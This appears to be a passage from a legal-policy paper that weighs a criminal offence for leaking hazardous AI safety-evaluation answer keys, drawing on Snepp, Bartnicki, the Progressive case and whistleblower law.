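In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a secrecy agreement against Frank Snepp, a former Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officer. Snepp had promised not to publish anything about the agency without its approval, then published a book on the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. The Court still made him surrender all his profits from the book because he had breached a duty of trust.

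Snepp's case is good authority for holding signatories to their agreements. It also shows that the government can take a leaker's earnings without proving its own loss, which an ordinary contract claim rarely allows. But Snepp was an intelligence officer with access to many secrets, and a court might hesitate to treat a volunteer who checks 15 answers the same way. In *McGehee v. Casey* (1983), another case about a former CIA officer, a federal appeals court wrote that the government has no legitimate interest in censoring unclassified material. A statute covering hazardous but unclassified files would need convincing evidence of danger to overcome that objection.

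*Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) protects some people who publish illegally recorded material that they never agreed to keep confidential. An unknown person illegally recorded a phone call in which a Pennsylvania union official talked about blowing up school board members' porches. Someone left the tape in the mailbox of a local activist, who gave it to a radio host, who played it on air. Federal law prohibited the broadcast because the host had reason to know that the recording was illegal. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected him because he had no part in the recording, had obtained the tape lawfully, and had broadcast something of public concern.

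In its ruling, the Court did not question the law's power to punish whoever made the recording. Two of the six justices in the majority also wrote separately that they were deciding only a narrow case, in which the tape revealed a possible threat to people's safety. A pathogen protocol would create such a threat rather than reveal one, so those justices' reasoning might favour the government.

In the *Progressive* case, Judge Robert Warren barred a publisher that had signed no agreement from printing an article. He relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly authorised such orders, and on the scale of the possible harm. He also thought readers could debate nuclear policy without the article's technical details. The same distinction would be useful for AI evaluations, since a newspaper could report that a model gave users a complete weapon protocol without printing the protocol.

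The case is weak authority, however, because no appeals court ruled on it. Warren's order also blocked publication only from March to September 1979, and the magazine published its article that November.

Suppose a blogger finds the non-profit's answer keys on a forum and reposts them, with the penalty warning visible on the first page. He knows they were leaked, but so did the radio host in *Bartnicki*. The government could argue that a laboratory protocol adds nothing to public debate and could help someone kill thousands of people. It would have a reasonable case if only a few people had seen the file. Once thousands had downloaded it, the government would struggle to show that punishing him was necessary, and the file would probably have spread that far by the time prosecutors identified him.

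### Published proposals

Gellman's bill, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* and California's SB 813 each contain part of such a law, but none would make it a crime for an individual to leak hazardous test questions. The offence described here would combine the signed agreement in Gellman's bill with the test of harm in the nuclear law.

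### Safety research

A criminal penalty could discourage the experts whom evaluators need as reviewers. Losing them could reduce the quality of the checking and increase the damage from each leak. If ten of the non-profit's 40 reviewers withdrew, the others would each have to check 20 questions instead of 15, and a single dishonest reviewer could leak 10 percent of the set instead of 7.5 percent.

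The narrower version limits this problem because only people who sign can be liable. It also leaves researchers free to write their own tests, whereas the nuclear rules bind anyone who "produces" protected information. But university lawyers might still advise staff not to sign, and nobody knows how many would follow that advice. Congress could begin with a few dozen highly dangerous protocols and see how many reviewers refuse to sign.

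### Independent rediscovery

The new offence should apply only to someone who disclosed the designated file or something taken from it, and the prosecutor should have to prove that the disclosed material came from that file. Watermarks and access records would help prove this. Two scientists can work out the same procedure from published papers, and it would be unfair to punish one because the other's version was secret. The law on infrastructure information has a suitable exception that lets people use information they obtained independently.

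This exception means the law could protect copies of a procedure but not the knowledge itself. While the *Progressive* case was pending, a researcher found a government report with sensitive details of hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. If the dangerous part of an answer key is already that easy to find, the office should refuse to designate it.

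### Overclassification

A designation office would tend to restrict too much, because officials can expect blame if they approve a release that later causes harm, while few people notice when a harmless document stays secret. Developers would also have reasons to encourage excessive restriction. The minimum-restriction rule and expiry dates would help, but officials could satisfy both with standard wording.

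An outside panel could check the office's decisions by re-examining a random sample each year. If 15 of 50 sampled designations had not met the legal test, the office would probably be restricting far too much, and Congress could require it to review the rest. Publishing these results would not reveal anything dangerous.

### Whistleblowers

In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for MacLean, holding by seven votes to two that the Whistleblower Protection Act covered his disclosure to the reporter. The Act does not protect disclosures "specifically prohibited by law", but the Court read "law" to mean a statute, and only TSA's regulations had specifically prohibited what he did. A new statute that directly banned disclosure could remove this protection even if Congress did not intend it to.

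The new law should state that an insider may warn an inspector general, a responsible committee of Congress or a named safety official, and may give them the complete material. The law on infrastructure information expressly preserves whistleblower disclosures of independently obtained information, and the nuclear statute protects the committees' access. But the Whistleblower Protection Act mainly covers federal employees, so the new law would also have to prohibit private employers and custodians from retaliating.

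Nondisclosure agreements need the same exception. They generally prevent signers from discussing the information covered (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2024), and a worried employee may not know that another law overrides the agreement. Federal agencies must already include a statement of whistleblower rights in these agreements with their employees. The new access agreements should put such a statement next to the penalty.

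Disclosures to the press are harder. An insider may have good reason to distrust officials, especially if the government helped to run the test. Since the offence would not cover scores or the fact that a model gave dangerous help, she could tell a reporter that the developer had lied and show a redacted transcript. She would risk prosecution only for handing over the working steps. This seems a fair compromise. A developer might claim that her redactions were inadequate, so the law could give her a defence if she had made a reasonable effort to remove the hazardous details.

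### Recipients abroad

Congress could apply the offence to disclosures outside the United States, but enforcement would depend on other governments. Extradition treaties usually require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. If a recipient at a British university leaked the non-profit's answer keys, the leak might not be a crime under British law, because the keys came from a private American organisation. The non-profit could instead share the keys through Britain's AI Security Institute, where the Official Secrets Act would cover staff and some outside experts.

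A foreign university could also agree to discipline its staff, and the evaluator could let the recipient read the questions on the evaluator's system instead of sending a file. These measures would work without an extradition request, although they would not give an American prosecutor power over someone abroad. The evaluator should probably withhold the most dangerous questions from a recipient in a country that would not cooperate, and export controls may require that anyway.
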